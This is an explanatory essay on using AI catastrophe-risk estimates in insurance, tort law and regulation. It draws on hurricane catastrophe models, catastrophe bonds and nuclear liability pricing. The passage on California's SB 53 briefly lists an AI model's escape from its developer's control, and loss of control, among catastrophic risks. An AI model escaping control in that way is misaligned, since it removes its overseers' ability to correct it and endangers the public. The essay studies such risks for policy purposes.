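# How insurers, courts and governments can use models of AI catastrophe risk

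## What insurers, courts and governments need from a risk estimate

A risk estimate gives the likelihood and severity of a harm. Insurers use such estimates to set prices, courts use them to judge whether someone put other people at too much risk, and governments use them to decide which activities to restrict. Many researchers and AI companies now warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. To act on that warning, an insurer needs to know how often losses will occur and how much they will cost. A court needs a legal wrong, a party with the right to sue, a causal link between the two and enough evidence. A government needs reasons it can defend in public for imposing costs on companies that may never have hurt anyone.

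### Pricing: a thousand fires and one flood

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses against fire, each worth $200,000. Each house has a 1 in 100 chance of burning down in a given year, and a fire in one doesn't change the chance of a fire in another. On average, ten houses burn down a year and the insurer pays out $2 million, so it must charge each owner a premium of at least $2,000. The insurer also holds capital, a reserve for worse-than-average years. It needs little capital, because more than 20 houses will burn down in fewer than one year in 500. Premiums and capital totaling $4 million are therefore nearly always enough.

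If the same houses were all in one valley and insured against a flood that destroys them all about once in 100 years, the average yearly loss would still be $2 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the other one, so it would go bankrupt in the flood year if it held $4 million, or even $100 million.

Holding $200 million is expensive because the investors who supply it want a return for the risk of losing it. Let *E* be the average yearly loss, *L* the sum the insurer must have on hand, and *r* the extra yearly return that investors demand. The total premium *P* must cover the average loss plus the return on the part of *L* that premiums don't supply, so *P* = *E* + *r*(*L* − *P*). With *r* at 5%, fire cover costs about $2,100 a house and flood cover about $11,400, nearly six times the average loss. An insurer that estimated only the average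 loss would have charged the same for both, because the average is the same.

The valley's problem is what insurers call accumulation, where one event causes losses on many policies. Selling more policies in the valley does not help. For fire, the typical swing in yearly losses falls from about 31% of the average with 1,000 houses to 10% with 10,000, but for the flood it stays at about ten times the average however many houses are insured. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses, does help. A reinsurer that covers the valley's flood also covers earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida. These disasters seldom strike in the same year, so the reinsurer can use the same capital to cover all of them.

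Customers create two further problems. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An owner with full cover, for example, may not bother with a smoke alarm. Insurers limit this with inspections, discounts for precautions, and deductibles that leave the owner part of the bill. Adverse selection concerns who buys insurance. If half the houses have sound wiring and a 0.5% yearly chance of fire, and half have bad wiring and a 1.5% chance, the average premium is still $2,000. Owners with sound wiring, whose expected loss is $1,000, may drop out. If they do, the insurer is left with only the houses with bad wiring, which have an expected loss of $3,000 each.

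An insurer covering AI has trouble with nearly every quantity in this example. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, applied the Berliner framework, nine tests insurers have long used to judge whether they can cover a new risk. It found that generative AI fails outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry. Information asymmetry is the bad-wiring problem, since insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, for what purpose, or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist.

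Accumulation may be the hardest of the problems, since thousands of unrelated businesses rely on the same few AI models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that this differs in kind from a hurricane, which arrives from outside and causes losses that rise with its measurable strength. A faulty update to a widely used model would simultaneously reach every business that had deployed it, and there would be no obvious scale for its severity. The paper groups pandemics with hurricanes, as risks reinsurers can handle by ordinary means, while CSIS groups them with terrorism and AI, as risks that defeat pooling. Either way, the reinsurer's usual remedy of spreading risk across regions is less effective when the same model runs on every continent. Spreading risk across AI companies does not seem to be enough either. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients'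 risks independent*, reported research from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warning that losses can be correlated even where the providers differ.

### Ruling: a wrong, a plaintiff, a cause and proof

A civil court rules on one party's claim against another, not on whether AI is dangerous, and the claim must be based on a legal wrong. For harm to strangers, the wrong is usually a tort. In an interview titled *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes a tort as roughly any civil wrong between private parties, such as careless driving, trespass or medical malpractice, other than a breach of contract. The plaintiff must also have the right to sue, called standing, which normally requires that the plaintiff personally suffered an injury. The wrong must have caused that injury, and the evidence must meet a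 standard of proof, which in most civil cases means that the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not.

That standard applies to the facts in dispute, which can include the size of a risk, so it does not require the disaster itself to be more likely than not. A plaintiff could try to show, on the balance of the evidence, that a developer knowingly ran a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster.

The larger obstacle is that courts examine so little of a developer's conduct. The most widely available claim is negligence, in which the plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares this with a case in which a driver runs someone over in an SUV and the court does not ask whether the driver needed so large a vehicle. By the same logic, a developer that runs all the customary tests before releasing a model will probably escape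 liability if a criminal then gets around the safeguards, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. An estimate of how dangerous it is to build such models at all does not establish whether the developer took reasonable care.

Weil would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that developers would pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Even then, Weil told Filan, a jury would ask what risk the people who trained and deployed this particular system should have seen when they made those decisions, not how likely AI is overall to cause human extinction. A survey of expert opinion about AI in general helps little with that question, while test results for the system and records of what its developers knew help much more.

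A lawsuit filed in November 2026 shows how these requirements apply to a warning of extinction. Four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading AI companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint warns of a technology that "could kill us all", but the plaintiffs also had to allege a legal wrong and an injury of their own. They allege that the companies violated California's unfair competition law by putting public health at risk and by disrupting other people's use of their property, including computer systems. They say they were injured because they had to divert money and staff time from other work.

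### Regulating: reasons that stand up in public

A legislature can act before anyone is injured and without setting a price, but it has to justify the burden of its rules to voters and to the companies that must follow them.

California did so in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In its opening findings, the legislature says "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unless developers take reasonable precautions (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It also finds that companies' voluntary safety reports are too inconsistent to protect the public. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or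 to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control.

So the definition has a casualty figure and a dollar figure but no probability. New York has adopted the same wording, effective January 1, 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm DWT. Both states could omit a probability partly because they require fairly little. Developers must publish reports and notify the state of serious incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's fines for failing to report start at $1 million and rise to $3 million. A rule that stopped a company from training its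 next model would cost that company far more, and opponents of the rule would certainly ask how large the danger is.

### Ordinary, catastrophic and existential harm

How a risk estimate can be used also depends on who survives the event. An ordinary AI harm affects one customer or a few people, as when a chatbot gives a business wrong advice or a model copies a protected text. Like house fires, such losses are frequent, mostly independent and limited in size. Conventional insurance needs these conditions, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026).

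A catastrophic harm means thousands of deaths or many billions of dollars in damage, in a world that otherwise carries on. Victims can still sue, but there may not be enough money to pay them. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that a single company could get no more than $20 billion in coverage by stacking several policies. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, though court awards tend to be somewhat lower. At the regulators' value, these limits correspond to between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, about nine times the $1.1 trillion that Trout gives as the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers. California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion, so an event can be catastrophic in law and still small enough,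 in principle, for an insurer to cover.

Beyond the limits, a company becomes judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. A $500 billion disaster would cost a firm worth $20 billion no more than a $20 billion disaster would. The largest technology companies are a partial exception. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt them, though a much larger one might.

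Existential harm, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, removes the remaining means of compensation. Extinction would leave no claimant, no insurer and no court to enforce a claim. Survivors of a collapse would have claims but probably no working legal system in which to bring them. Governments, which step in when private insurers fail, could not do so here because they too are judgment-proof against existential risks, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

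Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. In an example Weil gave Filan, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths. The second is a hundred times less likely, but with eight billion people alive it amounts to 8,000. These probabilities are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the chance of extinction were 1 in a billion, it would add only eight expected deaths.

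A model of extinction risk is useful only for prevention. Governments might use it to justify a ban or a safety rule, or to set a charge that a developer pays before training a system. Trout proposes such a charge and accepts that it would amount to a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company bear the expected cost it imposes on others. The money would fund safety research and other public programmes, since nobody could collect it as compensation after extinction. Trout also argues that measures against survivable disasters should reduce existential risk to the extent that the two kinds of disaster share causes. How far they do is an empirical question, and much of the case for using insurance and lawsuits against existential risk depends on the answer.

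### Possibility, probability and model

People who warn of an AI disaster may be offering an argument that it is possible, an estimate of its probability, or a model of how it would cause losses. In a valley that might flood, a farmer who remembers water in the fields can argue that a flood is possible. A hydrologist with long records can give it a probability, such as 1 in 100 a year. An engineer can build a model that links rainfall to river height, the depth of water in each house, and repair costs. Only the engineer can estimate how the losses would change if the town raised the levee by half a metre.

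Most warnings about AI are like the farmer's or the hydrologist's. California's finding that "there is concern" is an argument from possibility. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a probability of 1 in 4 that AI's future goes "really, really badly", as Swenson reported. An insurer cannot turn that number on its own into a premium, because it has no time period or amount of money attached and is not about any one system. Insurers of hurricanes and earthquakes rely on models like the engineer's, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that AI insurance needs the same.

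A probability alone is sometimes enough if the contract is narrow. AI Frontiers proposes a bond whose investors lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurs. Because they cannot lose more than they put in, nobody has to estimate how far the damage would exceed that amount. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty, for a total yearly charge of 10% to 14%. The 2% is a guess, and both the added amount and the total depend on it.

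To prevent harm by prescribing safety measures, a government has to know which measures work, and therefore something about what causes the harm. Weil's main argument for liability, as put to Filan, is that the government doesn't need this knowledge, because developers who expect to pay for the harm have a reason to work out the precautions themselves. But the threat of payment weakens as the harm grows beyond what anyone can pay, and then someone other than the developer has to decide how much caution is enough. The practical use of AI risk estimates depends on whether an argument, a probability or a full model should be enough for that decision, and for those of insurers and courts.

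## How catastrophe models price rare disasters

A catastrophe model is a computer model that simulates many possible disasters and calculates the losses each would cause to a set of insured parties. Insurers use one when their own claims records are too short to set a price, as with a flood that happens about once in 100 years. The models work through tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events and do not forecast what will happen, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), a training note on disaster finance. Hurricane models are among the oldest and most closely reviewed, so they are the best example.

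### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A hurricane model starts from an event set, a catalogue of simulated storms that gives each one a track, a strength and a yearly frequency. Modellers build it from records of past hurricanes and the physics of how storms form and move. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the guide to a shared modelling platform, describes event sets that often cover 10,000 simulated years under current conditions. Modellers then merge very similar storms and add their frequencies, so that the model runs faster.

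Catastrophe models can simulate 10,000 years of hurricanes, but they rely on a much shorter historical record. Only four hurricanes are known to have struck the continental United States at Category 5, the highest strength, since 1900, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026). Four storms in about 126 years give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate that runs from one every 115 years to one every 12 years. Modellers narrow that range by also using data from weaker storms. They fit probability distributions to the pressure, size, speed and direction of recorded hurricanes, then draw new combinations that are physically possible.

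The hazard module calculates how intense one storm would be at each location. In Oasis LMF's description of wind modelling, the module simulates the storm at intervals of perhaps 15 minutes, accounts for hills and rough ground, and records the strongest three-second gust at every point on a grid. This map of gusts is called the storm's footprint.

The insurer supplies the exposure data, which list each insured building's location, construction, age, height and replacement cost, along with the policy terms. Errors are common. The Insurance Journal piece, written by someone who began at the modelling firm RMS in 1998, reports that some portfolios still have outdated values and buildings in the wrong construction class. A model given such data returns a "confident, precise, and wrong answer".

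A vulnerability curve then converts the gust speed at a building into a damage ratio, which is the cost of repair divided by the cost of replacement. Engineers base the curves on building research and past claims, and use different curves for different types of building, such as wooden and masonry houses. Similar houses on one street can suffer very different damage in the same wind, so the model gives each gust speed a spread of damage ratios as well as an average.

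Finally, the financial module applies the policy terms. Suppose a simulated storm hits a wooden house insured for $300,000 with a 130 mph gust, and the curve gives average damage of 20%, or $60,000. If the policy has a $6,000 deductible, the insurer pays $54,000. If it also has a $50,000 limit on wind damage, the insurer pays $50,000. Adding up the payments on every policy gives the insurer's loss from that storm. Repeating the calculation for every storm gives an event loss table, in which each row lists a storm's frequency and the loss it causes.

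### Measuring the risk

A real event loss table has thousands of rows, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. In each row, the last two columns cover all events that cost at least as much as that row's event.

| Loss | Yearly frequency | Frequency × loss | Frequency of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1 | $1 million | 0.125 | 8 years |
| $100 million | 0.02 | $2 million | 0.025 | 40 years |
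| $500 million | 0.004 | $2 million | 0.005 | 200 years |
| $2 billion | 0.001 | $2 million | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The average annual loss (AAL) is the sum of each event's frequency times its loss. If event *i* has frequency *f*ᵢ and loss *L*ᵢ, then *AAL* = Σ *f*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, which here comes to $7 million.

The exceedance probability curve gives, for each size of loss, the chance of at least one loss that large or larger in a year. Let *F*(*x*) be the combined yearly frequency of all events that cost *x* or more. If events strike independently, the chance of at least one in a year is *EP*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*F*(*x*)), which is almost the same as *F*(*x*) for rare events. The frequency of a loss of $500 million or more is 0.005, and the probability is 0.499%. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper, uses a slightly different formula that gives 0.4996%.

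That paper also distinguishes two versions of the curve. An occurrence curve counts only the largest event in each year, and an aggregate curve adds up all the events in the year. An insurer whose reinsurance covers single storms needs the occurrence curve, while one that wants to know whether it would survive three medium-sized hurricanes in a season needs the aggregate curve.

In a catastrophe model, the probable maximum loss is the loss on the curve at a stated small yearly chance. The 1-in-*n* loss is the largest *x* for which *F*(*x*) is at least 1/*n*, so the 1-in-200 loss in the example is $500 million. The term "probable maximum loss" comes from fire insurance in the early 1900s, according to the documentation of Aggregate, a software package for actuaries. It then meant the worst fire a building was likely to suffer if its sprinklers and other protections worked.

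*Modeling Fundamentals* (Sly and Ma, 2013) defines tail value at risk as the average loss beyond a chosen point on the curve. To calculate it for the worst 1 in 200 years, modelers take the largest events whose frequencies add up to 0.005, multiply each event's frequency by its loss, add the results, and divide by 0.005. Here that is ($2 million + $2 million) ÷ 0.005, or $800 million.

Most of these results depend on the rarest event, whose frequency is also the hardest to know. The next table changes only that event.

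| Change to the rarest event | Average annual loss | 1-in-200 loss | Tail value at risk, worst 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | $500 million | $800 million |
| Left out of the model | $5 million | $100 million | $420 million |
| Ten times as frequent | $25 million | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Ten times as costly | $25 million | $500 million | $4.4 billion |

If the $2 billion event happens once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000, the average annual loss more than triples and the 1-in-200 loss quadruples. If the insurer must hold enough money to cover the 1-in-200 loss and its investors want an extra 5% a year on that money, as in the earlier fire and flood example, its total premium rises from about $30 million to about $119 million.

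The insurer could hardly distinguish between the two frequencies using its own records. A century without the event has a 90% chance if the annual frequency is 0.001 and a 37% chance if it is 0.01. Such a record therefore favours the lower frequency by only about 2.5 to 1, which is too weak to justify a fourfold difference in price.

The last row shows a weakness in the probable maximum loss. When the rarest event costs $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the 1-in-200 loss does not change, because the event is rarer than 1 in 200. Tail value at risk rises, but only if the modeller has put the right loss in the table.

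### Hurricane Andrew

Karen Clark founded the first catastrophe modelling firm, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987. Most insurers then projected hurricane losses from past claims, and five years later AIR had only about 30 clients, as Clark told Johnson (2017) in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*.

On August 24, 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami. Within hours, the modelling firm AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. According to Insurance Journal, the industry's early projections were in the mid-single-digit billions of dollars, and Churney and Ma, writing for AIR, recall that insurers were sceptical of the firm's estimate. Insured losses eventually totalled $15.5 billion.

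Official sources count at least 11 insurers that failed because of Hurricane Andrew, while the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, counts at least 16 failures during 1992 and 1993. The failed companies left nearly 25,000 claims worth $500 million unpaid, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). In *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers*, written in November 1992, Clark (1992) argued that none of this should have surprised anyone. Clark wrote that Andrew was "not the 'Big One'" and found it disturbing that so many people were treating it as a freak storm.

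Insurers adopted the models widely over the next few years, and the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles gave them another reason to. But AIR's success with Andrew had tested only part of its model. The firm already knew the storm's track and strength when it made its estimate, so the result was a good test of how the model calculated damage from wind and claims from damage. It barely tested the model's assumptions about how often such storms occur, because one landfall is little evidence of whether to expect the next in 20 years or 200.

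Andrew also shows why insurers cannot estimate future losses from past losses alone. Florida's population has grown by about 72% since 1992, and building costs have risen too. Insurance Journal reports that the same storm on the same track would now cost insurers about $100 billion, according to the modelling firms RMS and Verisk, which now owns AIR. Karen Clark & Company (KCC), a firm Clark founded later, estimates $70 billion. A direct hit on Miami would cost more than $200 billion. Because the firms modelled the same storm, the $30 billion gap between their estimates comes from their assumptions about buildings, damage and repair costs. It does not include any disagreement about how often such storms occur.

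### How regulators came to rely on models

After Andrew, Florida insurers wanted to raise prices using models that modelling firms had built and kept secret, and state officials had no good way to check them. In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to check the models. When an insurer asks the state to approve its home insurance prices, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* requires it to base its hurricane loss estimates on methods the commission has accepted, without adjusting those methods. An insurer cannot, for example, take an accepted model and raise the storm frequencies to justify a higher price.

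The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out what a modelling firm must provide. The commission judges each model against standards for meteorology, statistics, vulnerability, actuarial work and computing, as well as general requirements such as staff qualifications. The firm must compare its results with actual claims and with losses from known hurricanes. It must also explain every change since the model's last accepted version and show how much each one moved average losses. For chances ranging from 1 in 5 to 1 in 1,000, it must give lower and upper loss levels as well as the expected one.

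A team of outside specialists also visits the firm to examine the model, including trade secrets the firm would not reveal at a public meeting. One such team spent four days with the modelling firm Impact Forecasting in April 2025, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025).

The law calls for models that are "accurate or reliable" but does not define either word, and nobody can check a 1-in-200 loss against 200 years of claims on today's houses. The commission treats a model as accurate if it meets the standards, and as reliable if repeated use gives statistically similar results without known bias. It acknowledges in its report that an accurate model need not match known facts exactly. When the commission accepts a model, it is therefore finding that competent people built the model by sound methods and tested it where they could. A state can base prices on that finding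 without settling what the true loss is.

The commission's acceptance of a model offers limited assurance. Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025) reported that all six models submitted for the latest completed review passed. This is weak evidence of leniency, because firms can correct faults before the commission votes. But the review passed all three firms behind the $70 billion and $100 billion estimates for Andrew. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for a meteorologist and a statistician, which left it more dependent on its visiting specialists.

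European regulators use models to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. The European Union's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. This requirement covers every kind of risk together, including falls in the value of investments, so a catastrophe model is only one input. Insurers may calculate this amount with a standard formula or, with their supervisor's approval, their own model.

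A 1-in-200 rule, like the 1-in-200 loss it is based on, does not account for how large the rarer losses are. A lower threshold for capital would make sense if society can tolerate an insurer failing every couple of centuries, but less so when the losses beyond the threshold would fall on everyone else.

### How catastrophe bonds work

Investors outside the insurance industry also came to depend on the models. According to AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*, the storm eventually led to insurance-linked securities, which are investments whose returns depend on disasters. The best known are catastrophe bonds.

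An insurer that wants protection sponsors a separate company, which sells bonds and puts the investors' money in safe assets. The insurer pays this company a regular premium, which goes to the investors along with the interest on the assets. If a defined disaster happens during the bond's term, typically about three years, some or all of the money goes to the insurer. If not, investors get it back at the end. Because the money is already set aside, the insurer does not depend on a reinsurer's ability to pay after a huge disaster.

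Suppose the insurer in the four-event example sells a $400 million bond to cover the part of any loss between $100 million and $500 million. The $500 million and $2 billion events would each use up the whole bond, and their combined yearly frequency is 0.005. Investors should expect to lose an average of 0.5% a year, and they will want a premium well above that for bearing the risk. If the rarest event is ten times as frequent, the expected loss rises to 1.4%, and a premium that looked generous may be a poor deal. Sellers of these bonds usually give investors a modelling firm's estimate of the expected loss. The AI disaster bond that AI Frontiers proposes has only a guess of 2% instead.

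The contract also has to state what counts as the disaster, which is called the trigger:

- An indemnity trigger depends on the insurer's own losses. The payout matches what the insurer needs, but adjusting all the claims takes time, and investors have to trust how the insurer handles them.
- An industry-loss trigger depends on an independent estimate of losses across all insurers.
- A parametric trigger depends on a physical measurement, such as wind speed or air pressure in a given area. It can pay within weeks, and neither side can influence it.
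- A modelled-loss trigger runs the measurements of the real storm through a catastrophe model that both sides fixed in advance, and pays according to the result.

Any trigger other than the insurer's own losses creates basis risk, the chance that the payout does not match the loss. Hurricane Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami, so a bond that paid only for a landfall within 15 miles of downtown would have paid nothing. With a modelled-loss trigger, the two sides agree to base the payout on the model's estimate of the loss even if actual claims differ, so an error in the model transfers money from one side to the other.

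### What the models missed in Hurricane Katrina

Thirteen years after Andrew, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and exposed a gap in hurricane models, which had concentrated on wind. Better estimates of storm frequency could not have closed that gap. *Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024), published by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that Katrina caused more losses through flooding than through wind. Evacuation and political decisions also affected the losses, as did demand surge, the rise in the price of labour and materials when a whole region needs repairs at once.

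Modellers responded by adding flooding and other secondary effects, and using economic and social research to estimate how a very large disaster increases its own cost. The record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 also led insurers to focus more on aggregate losses, because an insurer that had planned for one bad storm could still run short of money after several.

A missing cause of loss is more dangerous than an uncertain frequency. An insurer that doubts a frequency can rerun the model with a higher one and see how the price changes. But if the model omits flooding, every run leaves out flood losses, and the results look no less precise.

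Some pioneers of these models worried that insurers had come to trust the output too much. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), which draws on work by KCC, warned that relying on model-generated probable maximum losses often gave insurers a false sense of security, much as the old methods had in 1992. It recommended taking storms of a chosen return period and estimating the loss from each. KCC sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the four-event example supports the concern.

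### Physics, claims and outside review

Modelling firms now use AI to build weather models, and their methods show what insurers and regulators need before they will trust a result. Verisk starts from physical simulations of the global climate, then uses AI to correct errors in how often and how strongly extremes appear and to add local detail. The firm considers physics necessary for results that it can explain to clients and defend to regulators. Verisk is describing its own product, but its reasoning is sound. Physics limits how strong a simulated hurricane can be, including one stronger than any on record. Without that constraint, nobody could tell whether an AI-generated storm outside the historical record was possible.

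KCC is moving the same way for thunderstorms, winter storms and wildfires (Mixides, August 2026, *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight*). Its severe thunderstorm model processes more than 30 gigabytes of satellite, radar and weather data a day. Since 2018, the firm has also compared its estimates with insurance claims from real storms. These storms are frequent, so errors in the model show up quickly. KCC expects AI to cut the time a model update takes from months to days.

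Outside review moves more slowly. In October 2025 Florida's commission adopted its first standards on AI, which require firms to document how they use it to build a hurricane model and write its software. Firms had until November 1, 2026 to submit models under the new standards, and the commission plans to vote on them between May and July 2027. It has a procedure for interim updates, but any reviewer would struggle to keep up with a hurricane model that changed every few days. Regulators elsewhere are still building expertise. State regulators adopted a primer on catastrophe modelling in August 2025, according to the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025) minutes.

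Insurers can use claims to test a model only for the kinds of event that have happened. Oasis LMF notes that data exist only for shorter return periods, and that users must judge the rest of the curve by expert opinion. Hurricane experts can draw on atmospheric physics, engineering and thousands of claims from smaller storms. Modellers of man-made disasters have much less to draw on, because an attacker can change tactics after studying the defences and no physical law fixes how often attacks occur.

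## How insurers priced nuclear, terrorist, pandemic and cyber disasters

Insurers have covered reactor accidents for more than 60 years, and have also sold cover against terrorist attacks, pandemics and computer attacks. In an appendix to his 2025 paper, Trout examines all four records and concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they recognise it, even with little data, but fail badly when they do not recognise it. If that is right, insurers could probably price AI disasters too, because many people have warned about them.

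Trout mostly judges the record by loss ratios, the claims an insurer pays over a period divided by the premiums it earns. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target, and treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims and one below 40% as a sign of overpricing. This works for house fires, but for the valley flood in the earlier example, the loss ratio is zero in 99 years out of 100, whether the insurer charges $10,000 a house or $10.

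By the end of 1971, the US pools that insured reactors against damage had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses, according to the actuary McClure. Despite this loss ratio of about 32%, the insurers opposed any cut in rates because one accident could cost more than twice all the premiums they had collected. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The damage to the plant cost the main commercial pool $300 million, according to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The pool's premiums from 1957 to 1979 totaled $242 million.

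### Reactor accidents

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, covers reactor owners' liability to the public. Its underwriters have too few claims to calculate a rate, so they rely mainly on judgement, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress that draws heavily on ANI's own account. The underwriters compare reactors by type, use, size, location, containment and operating history, and charge the most for a large reactor near a city.

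ANI also inspects each site and gives it an engineering rating. In the 1980s, a good rating could cut the premium by up to 20% and a bad one could raise it by up to 30% (Dubin and Rothwell 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. This is decent evidence that the insurers can tell a well-run reactor from a badly run one. It gives little indication of whether premiums are too high or too low overall, because a pool could rank every reactor correctly and still charge all of them ten times too much.

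To find out what accident rate the insurers had in mind, Chernick and colleagues worked backwards from the price. Let *R* be the yearly premium for a reactor, *N* the share that goes on expenses, *F* the share of all losses that comes from major accidents, and *S* the insurer's payout in a major accident. The implied yearly chance of a major accident is then

*P* = *R*(1 − *N*)*F* / *S*

The average premium for ANI's liability cover in 1981 was $380,000. Chernick and colleagues estimated that expenses took up 30% of the premium, that major accidents accounted for 99% of expected losses, and that the payout for a major accident would be $73 million to $93 million. These figures imply that the chance of a major accident was between about 1 in 350 and 1 in 280. They then adjusted for interest and refunds, which widened the range, and did similar calculations for three other nuclear insurance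 schemes. They settled on about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

Trout compares the insurers' estimate with the Rasmussen Report, the government's 1975 study of reactor safety, which put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Trout calls the gap two orders of magnitude, though it is a factor of 50, and presents the insurers' estimate as evidence that they judged the risk accurately in advance.

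But the premiums dated from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. US light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had by then run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident, so anyone could have come close to the insurers' figure by dividing one by 517. The accident also shaped the calculation, since ANI's other reactor liability claims had cost less than $350,000 altogether, which is where the 99% comes from. An earlier estimate from insurance premiums, which Denenberg published in 1973, used a different method and gave 1 in 1,700.

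The two figures also measure different events. The Rasmussen team counted core melts and expected most of them to do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The insurers priced large claims, and Three Mile Island led to a $25 million settlement although it released little radiation. Chernick and colleagues themselves warned that the results were "not strictly comparable".

Trout cites Taylor (1992), an NRC study titled *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, for the claim that the insurers proved more accurate. The study mentions neither the insurers nor the Rasmussen Report. NRC staff had collected near misses, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and estimated the chance that each would have gone on to damage the core. They added up these chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years. The resulting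 index fell substantially after the 1970s. Taylor considered the trend sound but the absolute level very uncertain, partly because the method left out earthquakes, floods and high winds.

An earlier study of near misses supports Trout better. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, as the NRC (1982) told its licensing boards. That range includes the insurers' 1 in 400. The nuclear industry's safety institute then judged the estimate thirty times too high, according to a letter in the NRC's files (1983). The institute allowed for repairs made since Three Mile Island. It also added the years of operation up to 1982 but not the near misses from those years, which lowered its figure.

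| Published | Basis | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Liability premiums | Loss at the top of the cover | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1975 | Rasmussen Report | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1981 | Premiums after Three Mile Island | Large insured loss | 1 in 400 |
| 1982 | Near misses | Severe core damage | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| 1982 | Industry's revision of the near-miss study | Severe core damage | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700 |
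| 1987 | Liability premiums | Serious release with large damage off site | 1 in 110 |

The last row comes from Dubin and Rothwell, who assumed that administration took 60% of an average premium of $800,000. They concluded that the insurance was extremely expensive to run, that insurers saw far more danger than regulators did, or both. The three readings of the premiums over 14 years differ by a factor of about 15, and much of the difference depends on what each analyst assumed about expenses and payouts.

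The insurers' figure of 1 in 400 probably described the 1970s better than the Rasmussen Report's 1 in 20,000, but it was far too high for the decades that followed. Three Mile Island remains the only significant US accident to have led to nuclear liability claims, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, whose claims data run to 2018. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of even one such accident in the first 517 reactor-years is only 2.6%. After 1981, with about 70 reactors or more operating throughout, the country added at least 2,600 reactor-years. At 1 in 400, there should have been six or seven more accidents in that time, and the chance of none is below 0.2%. The most likely explanation is that reactors became much safer after 1979, as Taylor's trend suggests.

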